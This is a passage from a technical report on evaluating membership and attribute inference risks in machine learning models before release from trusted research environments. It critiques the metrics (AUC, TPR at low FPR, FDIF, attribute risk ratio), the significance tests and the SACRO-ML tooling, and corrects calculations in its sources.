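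Domingo-Ferrer was also a member of the team that wrote DARE UK's Green Paper, so this is not a dispute between people who protect data and people who want to release it. The review sets five conditions that must all hold before a membership attack is a genuine threat. It then checks 13 influential attacks against them, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset:

| Condition | What it requires | How many met it |
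|---|---|---|
| C0: sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population, nobody else in them matches the target but has a different confidential value, and the attacker's assumed knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered a whole population |
| C1: no overfitting | Accuracy on the training data is at most 10 percentage points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
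| C2: competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| C3: reliable attack | The attack finds some members with an FPR near 0, and its precision is at least 95% at a base rate of 10% | 16 of the 61 combinations |
| C4: affordable attack | The attack does not need several extra models or other heavy computation | 5 of the 13 attacks |

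No attack met all of C1 to C4 on any dataset. Two came close, both on a collection of handwritten digits, but one needed 50 extra models and the other was unreliable.

C3 is demanding. At a base rate of 10%, a precision of 95% requires a TPR 171 times the FPR. Some of the attacks that passed still identified very few members. One had perfect precision on the handwritten digits but identified only one member, and another identified about three in each of two photograph collections.

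Jebreel and colleagues warn that unnecessary protection can reduce a model's performance. In healthcare, even a 1% loss can be serious, especially in diagnosing rare diseases. When the data meet the conditions for disclosure, they recommend measures that address the cause, such as training on a sample of the population so that nobody can be sure who was included.

The counts for C1 and C2 are weaker evidence against the attacks than they appear. Both conditions describe the models that researchers chose to attack, and testing an attack only on a poor model doesn't show that it would fail on a good one. Many combinations also lacked the figures needed to judge. The LiRA experiments cited in the review are better evidence for its position, because Jebreel and Sánchez attacked well-trained models and found much less leakage.

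The review includes one contrary result for health data. On Texas-100, a table of hospital patients' records, LiRA identified 33.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. At a base rate of 10%, this gives a precision of about 97%, which is above the review's standard. The review had no accuracy figures to show whether the attacked model overfitted.

C0 is the most doubtful condition. A register of everyone in the country treated for a particular cancer is complete, but outsiders do not know who is on it. Learning that someone is on it would be highly revealing, so the paradox does not apply. The paradox depends on treating "the population" as one group, when the data may cover all the cancer patients but only a small part of the public. Jebreel and colleagues accept that disclosing someone's membership of, for example, an addiction treatment programme can violate their privacy without revealing anything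 else about them.

The review also sets a standard of certainty or near certainty, which makes sense for a claim that someone has to prove but not for an attacker willing to act on suspicion.

### Whether an accused owner can deny a claim

Rezaei and Liu consider a court case in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). An investigator attacks a company's model, gives the judge a list of people whose data the company allegedly used without permission, and shows that the attack has a very low false positive rate. The company responds by finding non-members who closely resemble the people on the list. If the attack flags many of these lookalikes too, the judge dismisses the case.

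Rezaei and Liu tested this defence on image classifiers. For one model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, they searched another public collection for the pictures most similar to those the attack had flagged. LiRA's FPR was about 100 times higher on these lookalikes (about 1.1%) than on ordinary non-members (0.011%). For another attack on a different model, the FPR rose more than 1,800-fold. Making tiny changes to known non-members, so that the model processed them much like the flagged pictures, also produced false positives. These models overfitted heavily, and photographs may have closer lookalikes than patients do, so the size of the effect in health records is unknown.

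Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks recognise a type of record that the model has memorised, but cannot reliably tell which record of that type was in the training data. They compare this with tests of firearms examiners, whose false positive rate was 0.02% when the gun that fired the bullet was always among the choices and 1.5% when it might be missing. Rezaei and Liu would not accept a membership attack as proof the way courts accept a DNA match, but they would let investigators use it as a lead.

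*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a defence that does not depend on lookalikes. Many models learn from one small batch of records at a time, and the owner can log every step. To deny using a record, the owner replaces each logged batch that contained it with one that does not but that changes the model in almost the same way. Anyone who repeats the steps in the altered log will get nearly the same model. The method worked for at least 98.8% of a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

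The altered log proves only that the model could have come from data without the record. The method also fails for outliers, the unusual records that influence a model most. The owner is therefore least able to deny membership for the people most at risk from an attack.

Kong and colleagues state that their results have no bearing on tests before release. A TRE already knows who is in its training data, and it tests the model to find out how much it reveals about those people, not whether anyone could prove in court that their data was used.

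### Why a few reliable identifications matter

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack succeeds if it can reliably violate the privacy of even a few people in a sensitive dataset. By the same reasoning, they would not count an attack as successful if it does well on average but is unreliable about each person. They agree with Jebreel and colleagues that an attack must be precise, but not about how many people it has to expose.

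TREs also tend to worry about false identifications. Ritchie and colleagues report that computing researchers weigh true positives against false ones, whereas TRE staff and data providers hold that nobody should be able to think they have identified someone, whether they are right or wrong. DARE UK's example of an employment agency shows how false identifications can harm people. If the agency turns away everyone its attack flags, and the attack has low precision, most of the candidates who lose an interview were never in the study.

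A model may also face better attacks after its release than any that exist today. The review's figures for CIFAR-10 show how much changed between the 2017 attack by Shokri and colleagues and LiRA in 2021:

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Precision at A = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on shadow models (2017) | 99% | 40% | 0.59 | 2.4% |
| LiRA (2021) | 2.2% | 0.001% | 0.02 | 96% |

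The researchers attacked different models, so the method does not account for all of the change. Still, a TRE that judged the danger in 2017 by precision would have concluded that an attacker could not usefully name anyone. A TRE that compared only the advantage of the two attacks would have thought the later one much less dangerous.

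## Average success, success at the extremes, and chance

Membership advantage and precision both describe an attack at one threshold. Reports on simulated attacks usually add metrics that depend on how the attack ranks the records by membership score. The three main ones answer different questions:

| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| AUC | Does a random member get a higher score than a random non-member? |
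| TPR at a low FPR | How many members can the attacker name with almost no false accusations? |
| Frequency difference (FDIF) | Are members more common among the highest-scored records than among the lowest-scored? |

The choice matters most when an attack is poor on average but certain about a few people.

### AUC

AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which the tester draws by plotting the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 below it.

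The AUC is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. The part of the curve with an FPR below 1%, where an attacker could identify members while wrongly flagging few non-members, can therefore contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. Nearly all of the AUC comes from thresholds at which the attack wrongly flags many non-members.

The AUC adds little for a checker who already has the largest advantage over all thresholds. If that advantage is D, the TPR can never exceed FPR + D, and it can never exceed 1 either, so

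AUC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2.

If a higher score always means stronger evidence of membership, the AUC is also at least ½ + D/2. For example, if the largest advantage D is 0.2, the AUC is between 0.60 and 0.68.

DARE UK sets no AUC above which a model is unsafe. It recommends reporting the AUC together with the probability of getting a value at least as high by chance. Random scores for M members and N non-members give an average AUC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

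√((M + N + 1) / (12MN)).

If the attack does no better than chance, the standard deviation of its AUC is 0.041 for 100 members and 100 non-members, and 0.013 for 1,000 of each. An AUC of 0.53 in the larger test is about as unlikely by chance as an AUC of 0.595 in the smaller one. A low p-value is evidence that the model leaks something, but even a tiny leak can produce one if the test is large enough. According to the older SACRO-ML documentation, a repetition of the worst-case attack counts as a success by default if the p-value of its AUC is 0.05 or less, regardless of the AUC itself.

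### Ten members exposed out of a hundred

DARE UK illustrates the weakness of the AUC with an example of 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack gives ten members a score of 1 and ten non-members a score of 0. The other 180 records get random scores in between, so the attack is certain and correct about 20 people but no better than guessing for the rest.

Suppose someone picks one member and one non-member at random. The chance that neither is among the twenty is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the attack then ranks the pair correctly half the time. In the remaining 19% of cases it is always right, so

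AUC = 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.595.

(The Green Paper prints 0.89 instead of 0.81, but its answer is correct.)

DARE UK calculates that random scores would give an AUC between 0.38 and 0.62, and concludes that 0.595 is well within the range of chance. That range extends three standard deviations on either side of 0.5, which is much wider than usual. An AUC of 0.595 is 2.3 standard deviations above 0.5, and random scores reach it only about one time in 100. A checker using the ordinary 5% test would usually notice this attack.

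The worry behind the example is still justified, because the AUC does fail if the same number of exposed people are part of a larger group. The next table compares DARE UK's example with one in which the attack is certain about ten of 1,000 members and ten of 1,000 non-members. The p-values give the probability that random scores would do at least as well:

| Metric | Ten of 100 | Ten of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
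| AUC | 0.595 (p = 0.01) | 0.510 (p = 0.22) |
| Advantage at a threshold that flags half the records | 0.10 (p = 0.08) | 0.01 (p = 0.33) |
| FDIF, top and bottom 10% | 0.50 (p = 0.0008) | 0.05 (p = 0.16) |
| FDIF, top and bottom ten records | 1 (p = 0.000001) | 1 (p = 0.000001) |
| Members scored above every non-member | At least 10 (p = 0.0008) | At least 10 (p = 0.001) |

In the larger group, the AUC and the advantage both look like the result of guessing.

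### FDIF

To calculate FDIF, the tester sorts all the records by membership score, takes the same number from the top and the bottom, and subtracts the share of members at the bottom from the share at the top. Random scores give an FDIF of 0 on average.

In DARE UK's example, 10% of the 200 records is 20. The top 20 contain the ten exposed members and ten records with random scores, about five of which are members, so the share of members is about 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The bottom 20 contain the ten exposed non-members and about five members, a share of 0.25. The expected FDIF is the difference, 0.5. DARE UK gives 1, which would be correct for the top and bottom 5%.

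The difference matters because the SACRO-ML documentation describes an attack as successful for some records if the p-value is low and FDIF is above 0.5. By default, FDIF compares the top and bottom 10% of records. The example used to justify the metric has an FDIF of 0.5 on average, so it would pass that test only about four times in ten. In the larger group, the default FDIF misses the exposed people because ten records identified with certainty have little effect among 200. Comparing smaller shares would reveal them, but a tester who tries many shares and reports the most alarming one is more likely to report a chance result. It is better to fix two or three shares in advance.

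Preen and Smith justify FDIF by considering an attacker who has some records known to be non-members. This attacker would prefer an attack that does not confidently label those records as members, and whose confident non-member predictions are correct.

The second part of this reasoning makes FDIF harder to interpret, because a high value can come entirely from the bottom of the ranking. In the earlier loss attack on CIFAR-10, members made up 48% of the top 1% of photographs and none of the bottom 1%. FDIF would be 0.48, yet the attack was no better than a coin toss at identifying members. For most health data, showing that someone was not in the study does much less harm than showing that they were. SACRO-ML calculates both shares as well as the difference, and a checker should look first at the top share, which is the precision of the attack's most confident predictions of membership at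 the base rate of the test.

FDIF also depends on that base rate. If 80% of the tested records are members, as in the heart failure example, an attack that puts only members in its top 10% and ranks the rest at random has an FDIF of about 0.2. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack would score about 0.55.

### TPR at a low FPR

To measure how many members an attacker can name with few mistakes, the tester limits the FPR and reports the highest TPR that the attack can reach. *DIME* (2026), which describes an attack on image generators, defines the version with a 1% limit as

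TPR at 1% FPR = max{TPR(τ) : FPR(τ) ≤ 0.01},

where τ is the threshold. It also reports an "attack success rate", the best average of the TPR and 1 − FPR over all thresholds, which is the largest advantage on a different scale.

TPR at a low FPR has become the usual headline figure in research since Carlini and colleagues recommended it in 2021. *Finding Connections* (2026), on attacks against synthetic data, reports the TPR at FPRs of 0, 0.1% and 1% and treats the AUC as secondary, on the grounds that an attacker who must accept many false positives cannot reliably link the leak to any particular record. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* considers TPR at a low FPR consistent with the test in EU data protection law of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out, and with recent guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's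 Office.

The choice of metric depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to audit privacy. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, when false alarms and missed members are about equally serious. For someone checking whether a developer used copyrighted works, missing a work may be worse than falsely flagging one. In that case, the framework limits the share of members that the attack misses and reports the share of non-members that the attack correctly rules out. A TRE that is about to release a model is conducting a privacy audit, so it should give most weight to the TPR at a low FPR.

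A single FPR limit can be arbitrary, since an attack might do well at 0.1% and badly at 0.2%. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports a partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve, and argues that it is more stable. For FPRs up to 1%, a perfect attack has a partial AUC of 0.01 and guessing has 0.00005, so software often rescales the result. Another option is to plot the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, as in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), because on linear axes all FPRs below 1% take up only the leftmost 1% of the graph's width.

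### How low an FPR a test can measure

The false positive rate (FPR) measured on N non-members is always a multiple of 1/N. With 200 non-members, the smallest non-zero FPR is 0.5%, so the test cannot distinguish an FPR of 0.1% from 0. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 non-members.

Even 1,000 give a rough estimate, because the result depends on a single person. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* measures this kind of uncertainty with the Clopper–Pearson interval. If an attack flags TP of P members, the interval for the TPR runs from

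B(α/2; TP, P − TP + 1) to B(1 − α/2; TP + 1, P − TP),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of a beta distribution lies, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The same formula works for the FPR if the tester puts in the non-members.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.9, the attack flagged 30 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members. The 95% interval for the TPR is reasonably narrow, at 2.0% to 4.3%. For the FPR it is 0.003% to 0.56%. At a base rate of 1% and a TPR of 3%, precision would be 92% at the lower end of the FPR interval and 5% at the upper end, so the test can't show whether the attacker would be right about nearly all of the people flagged or very few. The real uncertainty is greater, because the interval is calculated as if the tester had chosen the threshold without seeing these results.

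If an attack flags none of the N non-members in a test, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/N, the upper limit at 95% confidence. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 non-members and no false positives.

Small tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) attacked genomic models that several organisations had trained together without pooling their data. Full membership labels were available for only one organisation, with 116 records. With differential privacy at ε = 10, both attacks had a TPR of 0.00% at low FPRs, and the paper concludes that this validates the theoretical protection.

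That conclusion is too strong. With at most 116 non-members, any FPR limit below about 0.9% allows no false positives, so if one non-member has the highest score, the TPR is 0. A TPR of 0 also doesn't follow from the theory, since the guarantee at ε = 10 allows an advantage of up to 0.9999.

### Preen and Smith's significance test

Preen and Smith argue that an output checker needs to know how likely a given TPR is to occur by chance. For each FPR limit z, they propose counting the members and non-members above the threshold, then calculating the probability that the same number of records drawn at random from the whole set would include at least as many members.

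If M members and N non-members took part in the test, and the attack flagged TP members and FP non-members, the total flagged is n = TP + FP. The probability that a blind choice of n records would include at least TP members is

p = Σ C(M, i) × C(N, n − i) / C(M + N, n), for i from TP to the smaller of n and M,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this a one-tailed hypergeometric test. If p is below 0.05, the result is significant at the 5% level.

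The article prints a slightly different formula, which cannot be right because it adds up probabilities for samples of different sizes, so the total can exceed 1. If there are no false positives, the first term alone is 1, and the article's p-value would be zero or negative for any attack that found even one member. The version above follows the article's verbal description of the test.

If there are equal numbers of members and non-members and no false positives are allowed, at least five members have to score above every non-member for the result to be significant. Four would do so by chance about 6% of the time, and five about 3%. With one false positive, the attack has to flag at least seven members.

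The test cannot detect the exposure of one person, because the highest-scored record belongs to a member half the time by chance, however strong the evidence about that record is. A TRE with 1,000 members could have four people completely exposed and still get a result that isn't significant.

### What 451 significant results mean

Preen and Smith applied the test to their LiRA results for about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. The target models were decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models, trained on six datasets, most of them medical. Only 451 combinations had a significant TPR at an FPR of 0.01, and 97 had one at 0.001.

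The article's main text gives the FPRs as fractions, 0.01 (1%) and 0.001 (0.1%), but its list of metrics gives them as percentages, which would make the smaller one 0.001%. The fractions must be the intended reading, because measuring an FPR of 0.001% would take at least 100,000 non-members, and the largest dataset whose size the article gives has 5,000 records in total.

Some of the datasets are too small to measure even an FPR of 0.1%. If each dataset was split into three equal parts, those with 583, 1,177 and 1,776 patients provided about 194, 392 and 592 non-members. A single false positive among so few would put the FPR above 0.1%, so the result is the TPR with no false positives.

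A test at the 5% significance level gives a false positive in up to 5% of cases where there is no effect. Over 73,600 tests, chance alone could produce as many as 3,680 significant results. Only 451 results were significant, so chance could account for all of them, and they are not evidence that 451 models were vulnerable.

The results don't show that the other models were safe either. So few significant results suggest that the test rarely flags any model. One likely reason is that Preen and Smith averaged the metrics over ten runs. When the scores are random and the groups are the same size, about one member on average scores above every non-member. A single run will sometimes reach the five needed for significance, but an average of ten runs almost never will. The test would also miss a real leak that exposes two or three people per run.

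To judge one result out of so many, a tester could divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000007. A TRE testing one model has a milder version of the problem. If its report contains ten independent p-values, the chance that at least one is below 0.05 by luck is about 40%. The metrics in a real report are related, so the chance would be lower, but one p-value just under 0.05 is still weak evidence.

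### Why FDIF was nearly always significant

In the same experiments, FDIF was significant in nearly all cases. Even for the top and bottom 0.1% of records, it was significant for more than 55% of models that passed at least one of Preen and Smith's structural checks, and for 90% of those that failed them all. These checks take little computation and look for warning signs such as very small groups of patients in a tree.

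The contrast with the TPR is partly real, because FDIF uses both ends of the ranking and doesn't drop sharply if one non-member gets a very high score. The top and bottom 1% of about 785 records contain eight records each, which is enough for a strong result to be significant.

The figure for 0.1% is harder to believe because, on the three smaller datasets, 0.1% of the records in the attack is only one or two. With one record at each end, a perfect FDIF of 1 happens by chance about a quarter of the time, and with two at each end, about one time in 16. Neither is significant at the 5% level. With two at each end, the normal approximation described in the SACRO-ML documentation gives p = 0.02 instead of the correct value of about 0.06, so it can wrongly indicate significance when there are very few records.

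The stated percentages may also be wrong. The article's graphs label the three versions of FDIF 02, 01 and 001, and the text gives these as 2%, 1% and 0.1%. If the labels stand for 20%, 10% and 1%, the groups would be ten times as large and the high rate of significance much less surprising. This is plausible because SACRO-ML's default is 10%. Preen and Smith have released their data and analysis code, so another team could determine which percentages are correct and recalculate the p-values for the TPR.

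Until then, the comparison shows only that FDIF can detect a difference between the ends of the ranking in tests too small for the TPR at a low FPR to be informative. It does not show that nearly all of these models would allow an attacker to name members.

### Whether the metrics agree

Preen and Smith also compared how the metrics rank different settings from least to most risky. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For XGBoost models, averaged over the datasets, the results were:

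| Metric | τ with AUC | τ with advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | – | 0.90 |
| Advantage | 0.90 | – |
| FDIF | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| TPR at the higher FPR | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Test accuracy | 0.27 | 0.28 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.90 means that the AUC and the advantage put 95% of pairs in the same order. This is expected, because the largest advantage limits the AUC to a narrow range. The advantage and the TPR at an FPR of 0.001 order about 14% of pairs differently. The accuracy gap can be measured without an attack, yet it produces a ranking close to those of the attack metrics.

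Preen and Smith cite this agreement to justify using only the AUC in the rest of their analysis of settings. That is reasonable for finding the riskiest settings among hundreds. The settings ranged from a single shallow tree to 100 deep ones, and almost any metric will rank a very safe model below a very risky one for risk.

A release decision is different, because the checker has one model and needs to know how much it reveals. Two of the attacks in the previous section had an advantage of 0.2, one with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, and the other with a TPR of 0.201 and an FPR of 0.001. If each attack outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", both also have an AUC of 0.6. But at an FPR of 0.1%, the first can identify about 0.15% of members and the second 20.1%. A checker who had only the AUC and the advantage would treat the two models alike.

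Good agreement on average is also weak evidence about the exceptions, which the additional metrics are meant to detect. A model that exposes ten people in a thousand would rank among the lowest on AUC and advantage, alongside models that expose nobody.

### Measuring the risk to one record

All of these metrics combine results for many people into one figure. DARE UK's list of subjects for further work includes metrics that balance overall risk against the risk to particular groups. Several recent papers try to measure the risk to each record.

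A tester can use shadow models to measure membership advantage for a single person. Suppose the tester trains 50 models with a patient's record and 50 without it. If the attack classifies her as a member for 45 of the first group and five of the second, her TPR is 0.9, her FPR is 0.1 and her advantage is 0.8. Unlike Preen and Smith's test, this method can produce strong evidence about one person, because it repeats the attack across models instead of people. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) also uses membership advantage to audit the vulnerability of individual records.

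Training the shadow models takes extra computation, and the result describes only how much models trained this way reveal about the patient in general. The one model that the TRE wants to release may reveal more or less about her.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate each record's risk from the released model alone. They begin with linear regression, where they can calculate how much including a record improves the model's prediction for it. On average, the squared error is larger without the record than with it by approximately

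2ε²h / (n − p),

where n is the number of records and p the number of inputs. The other two terms describe the person. ε is the difference between her real outcome and the one that the true relationship would predict, and h measures how far her inputs are from the average, allowing for their spread and how they vary together.

If n − p is 1,000, a fairly typical patient might have an h of 10 and an ε of 1, which gives a difference of 0.02. A patient with an h of 40 and an ε of 3 has a difference of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Because the two factors multiply, the people most at risk have both unusual characteristics and an unexpected outcome. The risk to any one person falls as the dataset grows.

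For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer, which is usually linear. In their experiments, the resulting score identified the people most exposed to the strongest attacks better than a record's loss did, and it required no shadow models. They suggest it as a first filter. The score ranks people by risk but does not give the probability that an attack would succeed. It works only on models whose output changes smoothly with their parameters, so it cannot be used on the decision trees and forests in Preen and Smith's study.

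Xu and colleagues suggest that a TRE consider retraining the model without the people it has found to be most exposed. Dorseuil and colleagues advise against this, citing earlier research on the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most vulnerable records often exposes others that were previously safe. They propose using the scores to choose which records to test more thoroughly, or to give the most exposed people stronger protection during training.

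## Inferring a missing attribute

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to work out the rest. Release tests simulate a simple version, with only one attribute missing. The attacker tries each possible value and sees which one makes the model most confident. This can work because a model is often more confident about a record from its training data than about a near copy.

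DARE UK illustrates the attack with another invented story about an MP, whose weight and blood pressure are secret this time. A hospital publishes a model trained on 200 patients to predict the risk of cancer. The attacker knows the MP's age, that he smokes, and that he has diabetes and asthma. The attacker tries all 20 combinations of four weight groups and five blood pressure levels. The model's confidence is 93.8% for one combination and at most 57.7% for any other. The attacker correctly concludes that the MP is overweight with slightly high blood pressure. (The Green Paper's list of results has "high", but its text and the training data have "slightly high".) DARE UK adds that different model settings and many more patients like the MP in the training data could have prevented this.

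### The attack step by step

Some attributes are categorical, meaning that they have a fixed set of values, such as blood group. For these, SACRO-ML's *Source code for sacroml.attacks.attribute_attack* follows five steps:

1. Copy the record once for each possible value of the missing attribute.
2. Pass the copies through the target model and save the predicted outcome and the confidence for each.
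3. Discard any copy whose predicted outcome differs from the model's prediction for the real record.
4. If one remaining copy has a higher confidence than all the others, guess its value. If two or more tie for first place, make no guess.
5. Compare the guess with the real value.

The tester can also set a minimum confidence for making a guess, but the default is 0.

Requiring an exact match would be too strict for a continuous attribute, such as weight. The software tries 100 evenly spaced values between the attribute's minimum and maximum in the data, and records the lowest and highest of these at which the model's confidence peaks. It counts the record as at risk if both are within 10% of the real value and the real value gives the same peak confidence. For someone who weighs 80 kg, both must lie between 72 and 88 kg. According to Smith and colleagues, the 10% tolerance mirrors a common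 rule for hiding cells in published tables.

Three details of the code, as it stood in October 2025, can make a model look safer than it is:

- The software treats whole numbers as categorical, so a guess of 61 for a 62-year-old counts as wrong.
- Researchers often rescale an attribute so that its average is 0. Everyone below average then has a negative value, and the formula for the 10% tolerance can never count a negative value as at risk.
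- The confidence at the real value must exactly equal the highest of the 100 results. This is common for decision trees, whose confidence changes in steps. It is rare for neural networks, whose confidence usually changes smoothly.

A checker should find out whether these limits still apply in SACRO-ML 2.0.1 before relying on a low result for a continuous attribute.

### The attribute risk ratio

An attacker can guess a missing attribute correctly even when nothing has leaked. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* gives the example of guessing the sex of construction workers. If 98% of them are men, an attacker who always guesses "male" will be right 98% of the time without learning anything from any individual's record.

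The tester therefore repeats the attack on held-out records, where any success must come from general patterns or luck. The attribute risk ratio (ARR) compares the two results:

ARR = share of training records recovered / share of held-out records recovered.

If the attack recovers the attribute for 30% of training records and 20% of held-out records, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. DARE UK interprets the ratio as follows:

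| Ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attack cannot predict the attribute |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The attack recovers some values, but no more often for training records than for others, so the model reflects general patterns |
| Above 1 | The model contains something specific to its training records and should count as disclosive |

SACRO-ML's *Attribute Attack* says the software reports the ratio, but the October 2025 code prints only the figures needed to calculate it. For a categorical attribute, the report might state that the attack correctly inferred 60% of 50% of the training set. This means it guessed for half of the records and was right about 60% of those, or 30% of all records.

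### Where the ratio misleads

The ratio is unstable when both shares are very small. If the attack recovers two of 1,000 training records and one of 1,000 held-out records, the ratio is 2. But if each of the three recovered records were equally likely to come from either group, at least two would be training records half the time. The ratio is more reliable when the shares are larger, though still uncertain in a small test. With 1,000 records in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.5 is about 1.3 to 1.7. With 100 in each, it is about 0.9 to 2.5, so the model may not be leaking at all.

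Testing several attributes makes false alarms more likely. For a model that leaks nothing, the ratio exceeds 1 by chance about half the time, so a test of 20 attributes would produce about ten such ratios. Testing each attribute for significance reduces false alarms but, as with the membership metrics, does not eliminate them.

A ratio close to 1 can also hide a leak. If the attack recovers 80% of held-out records, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, however much the model reveals about its training records. If the attack recovers 50% of held-out records and 60% of training records, the ratio is only 1.2, but another 100 of every 1,000 people in the training data are exposed. The checker should therefore look at the difference between the shares as well as the ratio.

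The ratio can also be misleading when an attack is allowed to make no guess. Suppose the attack guesses for 30% of training records and is always right, but guesses for 60% of held-out records and is right half the time. It guesses correctly for 30% of each group, so the ratio is 1. Yet an attacker who knows that someone is in the training data can trust every guess about them. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* argues for measuring both how often an attack guesses and how often its guesses are right. In experiments on anonymised tables, this approach, combined with a better baseline, identified a risk in more than 25% of attacks that an older method had labelled safe.

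Finally, like membership advantage, the ratio is an average. According to *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), an attack can do badly across a whole dataset and still be very good at inferring the sensitive attributes of a few vulnerable groups.

### Results on the in-hospital mortality data

DARE UK tried the attack on models that predict whether patients will die in hospital. In typical results from a random forest, the attack estimated some continuous attributes, but not others, to within 10% significantly more often for training records than for held-out ones. Among the categorical attributes, the ratio was above 1 for high blood pressure and below 1 for coronary heart disease without a heart attack.

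DARE UK concludes that these attacks can be a significant threat to some models, but calls the results initial. The ratio below 1 is a reason for caution, because a model has no information specific to individuals outside its training data. Chance or ties in the model's confidence could explain that ratio, and might also explain some of the ratios slightly above 1.

The number of trees in a random forest and their maximum depth appeared to affect the risk strongly. The team trained models to predict from such settings whether a forest would be vulnerable. These models had a weighted accuracy of 87% to 99%, depending on the attribute. Such accuracy would be unlikely if the measured risks were mostly noise, but the training and test results came from the same dataset, so the pattern may not hold for other data.

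### Attribute advantage

Yeom and colleagues define attribute advantage as a difference instead of a ratio. It is the probability that the attacker guesses the attribute correctly for a training record, minus the same probability for a record from the general population. If the attacker guesses correctly for 30% of training records and 20% of records from the general population, the advantage is 0.10.

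They show that the advantage depends on how strongly the attribute affects the model's predictions, as well as on overfitting. Take the earlier model of the length of a hospital stay, whose errors have a standard deviation of one day for training patients and two days for new ones. The missing attribute has two equally common values, and changing it moves the prediction by τ days. The attacker knows how long the patient really stayed, and chooses the value that gives the closer prediction. The advantage is

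Φ(τ / 2σ_train) − Φ(τ / 2σ_new),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Effect of the attribute (τ) | Correct for training patients | Correct for new patients | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 52% | 51% | 0.01 |
| 2.7 days | 91% | 75% | 0.16 |
| 10 days | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The advantage is close to 0 when an attribute has almost no effect on the prediction, because the attribute is hard to recover for anyone, whether or not their record was in the training data. It is also close to 0 when the effect is very large, because the attacker is nearly always right for both groups.

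### Whether a general pattern counts as a leak

Yeom and colleagues also define an alternative advantage, which compares the attacker with a simulator that has no access to the model. The simulator is given the same facts about the person and how common each value of the missing attribute is among similar people, and it picks the most likely value. The alternative advantage is the attacker's success rate on training records minus the simulator's success rate on the general population.

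Under the main definition, an attacker who suspects that someone is not in the training data can increase the advantage by deliberately guessing wrong. The alternative definition removes this incentive. Yeom and colleagues accept the weakness in the main definition because an attacker who can exploit it has already learned something about membership. They prefer the main definition because advantage under the alternative rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if the model has only learned a general trend.

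That objection matters less if the simulator is perfect. A perfect simulator makes the best possible guess about a person outside the model's training data, so learning a general trend cannot by itself push the alternative advantage above 0. A real simulator has limited data, however, and the model may contain more information about the population than the simulator does.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much this matters. Imputation means filling in missing values from general patterns, without the target model. They ranked hospital patients by how likely each was to be Hispanic, and checked the top 100. The columns show how many other records the attacker had:

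| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Attack using the model's predictions | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's internal structure | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker gained little from the model when it had plenty of data, but with only 50 records, access to the model's internal structure doubled the success rate. Anyone with the model file has this access, but SACRO-ML's attribute attack uses only the predictions. Differentially private training did not remove the risk, because it limits what a model reveals about each record but not about the population.

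Jayaraman and Evans regard this as a privacy risk even for people outside the training data. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* disagrees, arguing that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of people who are not in it and have no connection to those who are. It cites a 2014 study of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack appeared to improve on the baseline by 22% when the baseline used only how common each value was, but by 3% when the baseline used held-out patients. *SoK* (2022), which restates privacy attacks as formal games, leaves the question open and suggests choosing a measure based on whose privacy the owner wants to protect.

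The held-out comparison is the right way to judge whether taking part in a study exposed someone. It does not show that the model is harmless to people who never took part, since an employer or insurer could still use a general pattern against them.

A TRE could also build a much better simulator than most attackers could. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* predicts each person's attribute from all the other original records, using whichever method works best. A TRE has those records, so it can check whether the target model reveals more about a person than everyone else's data does.

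### From attributes to membership, and back

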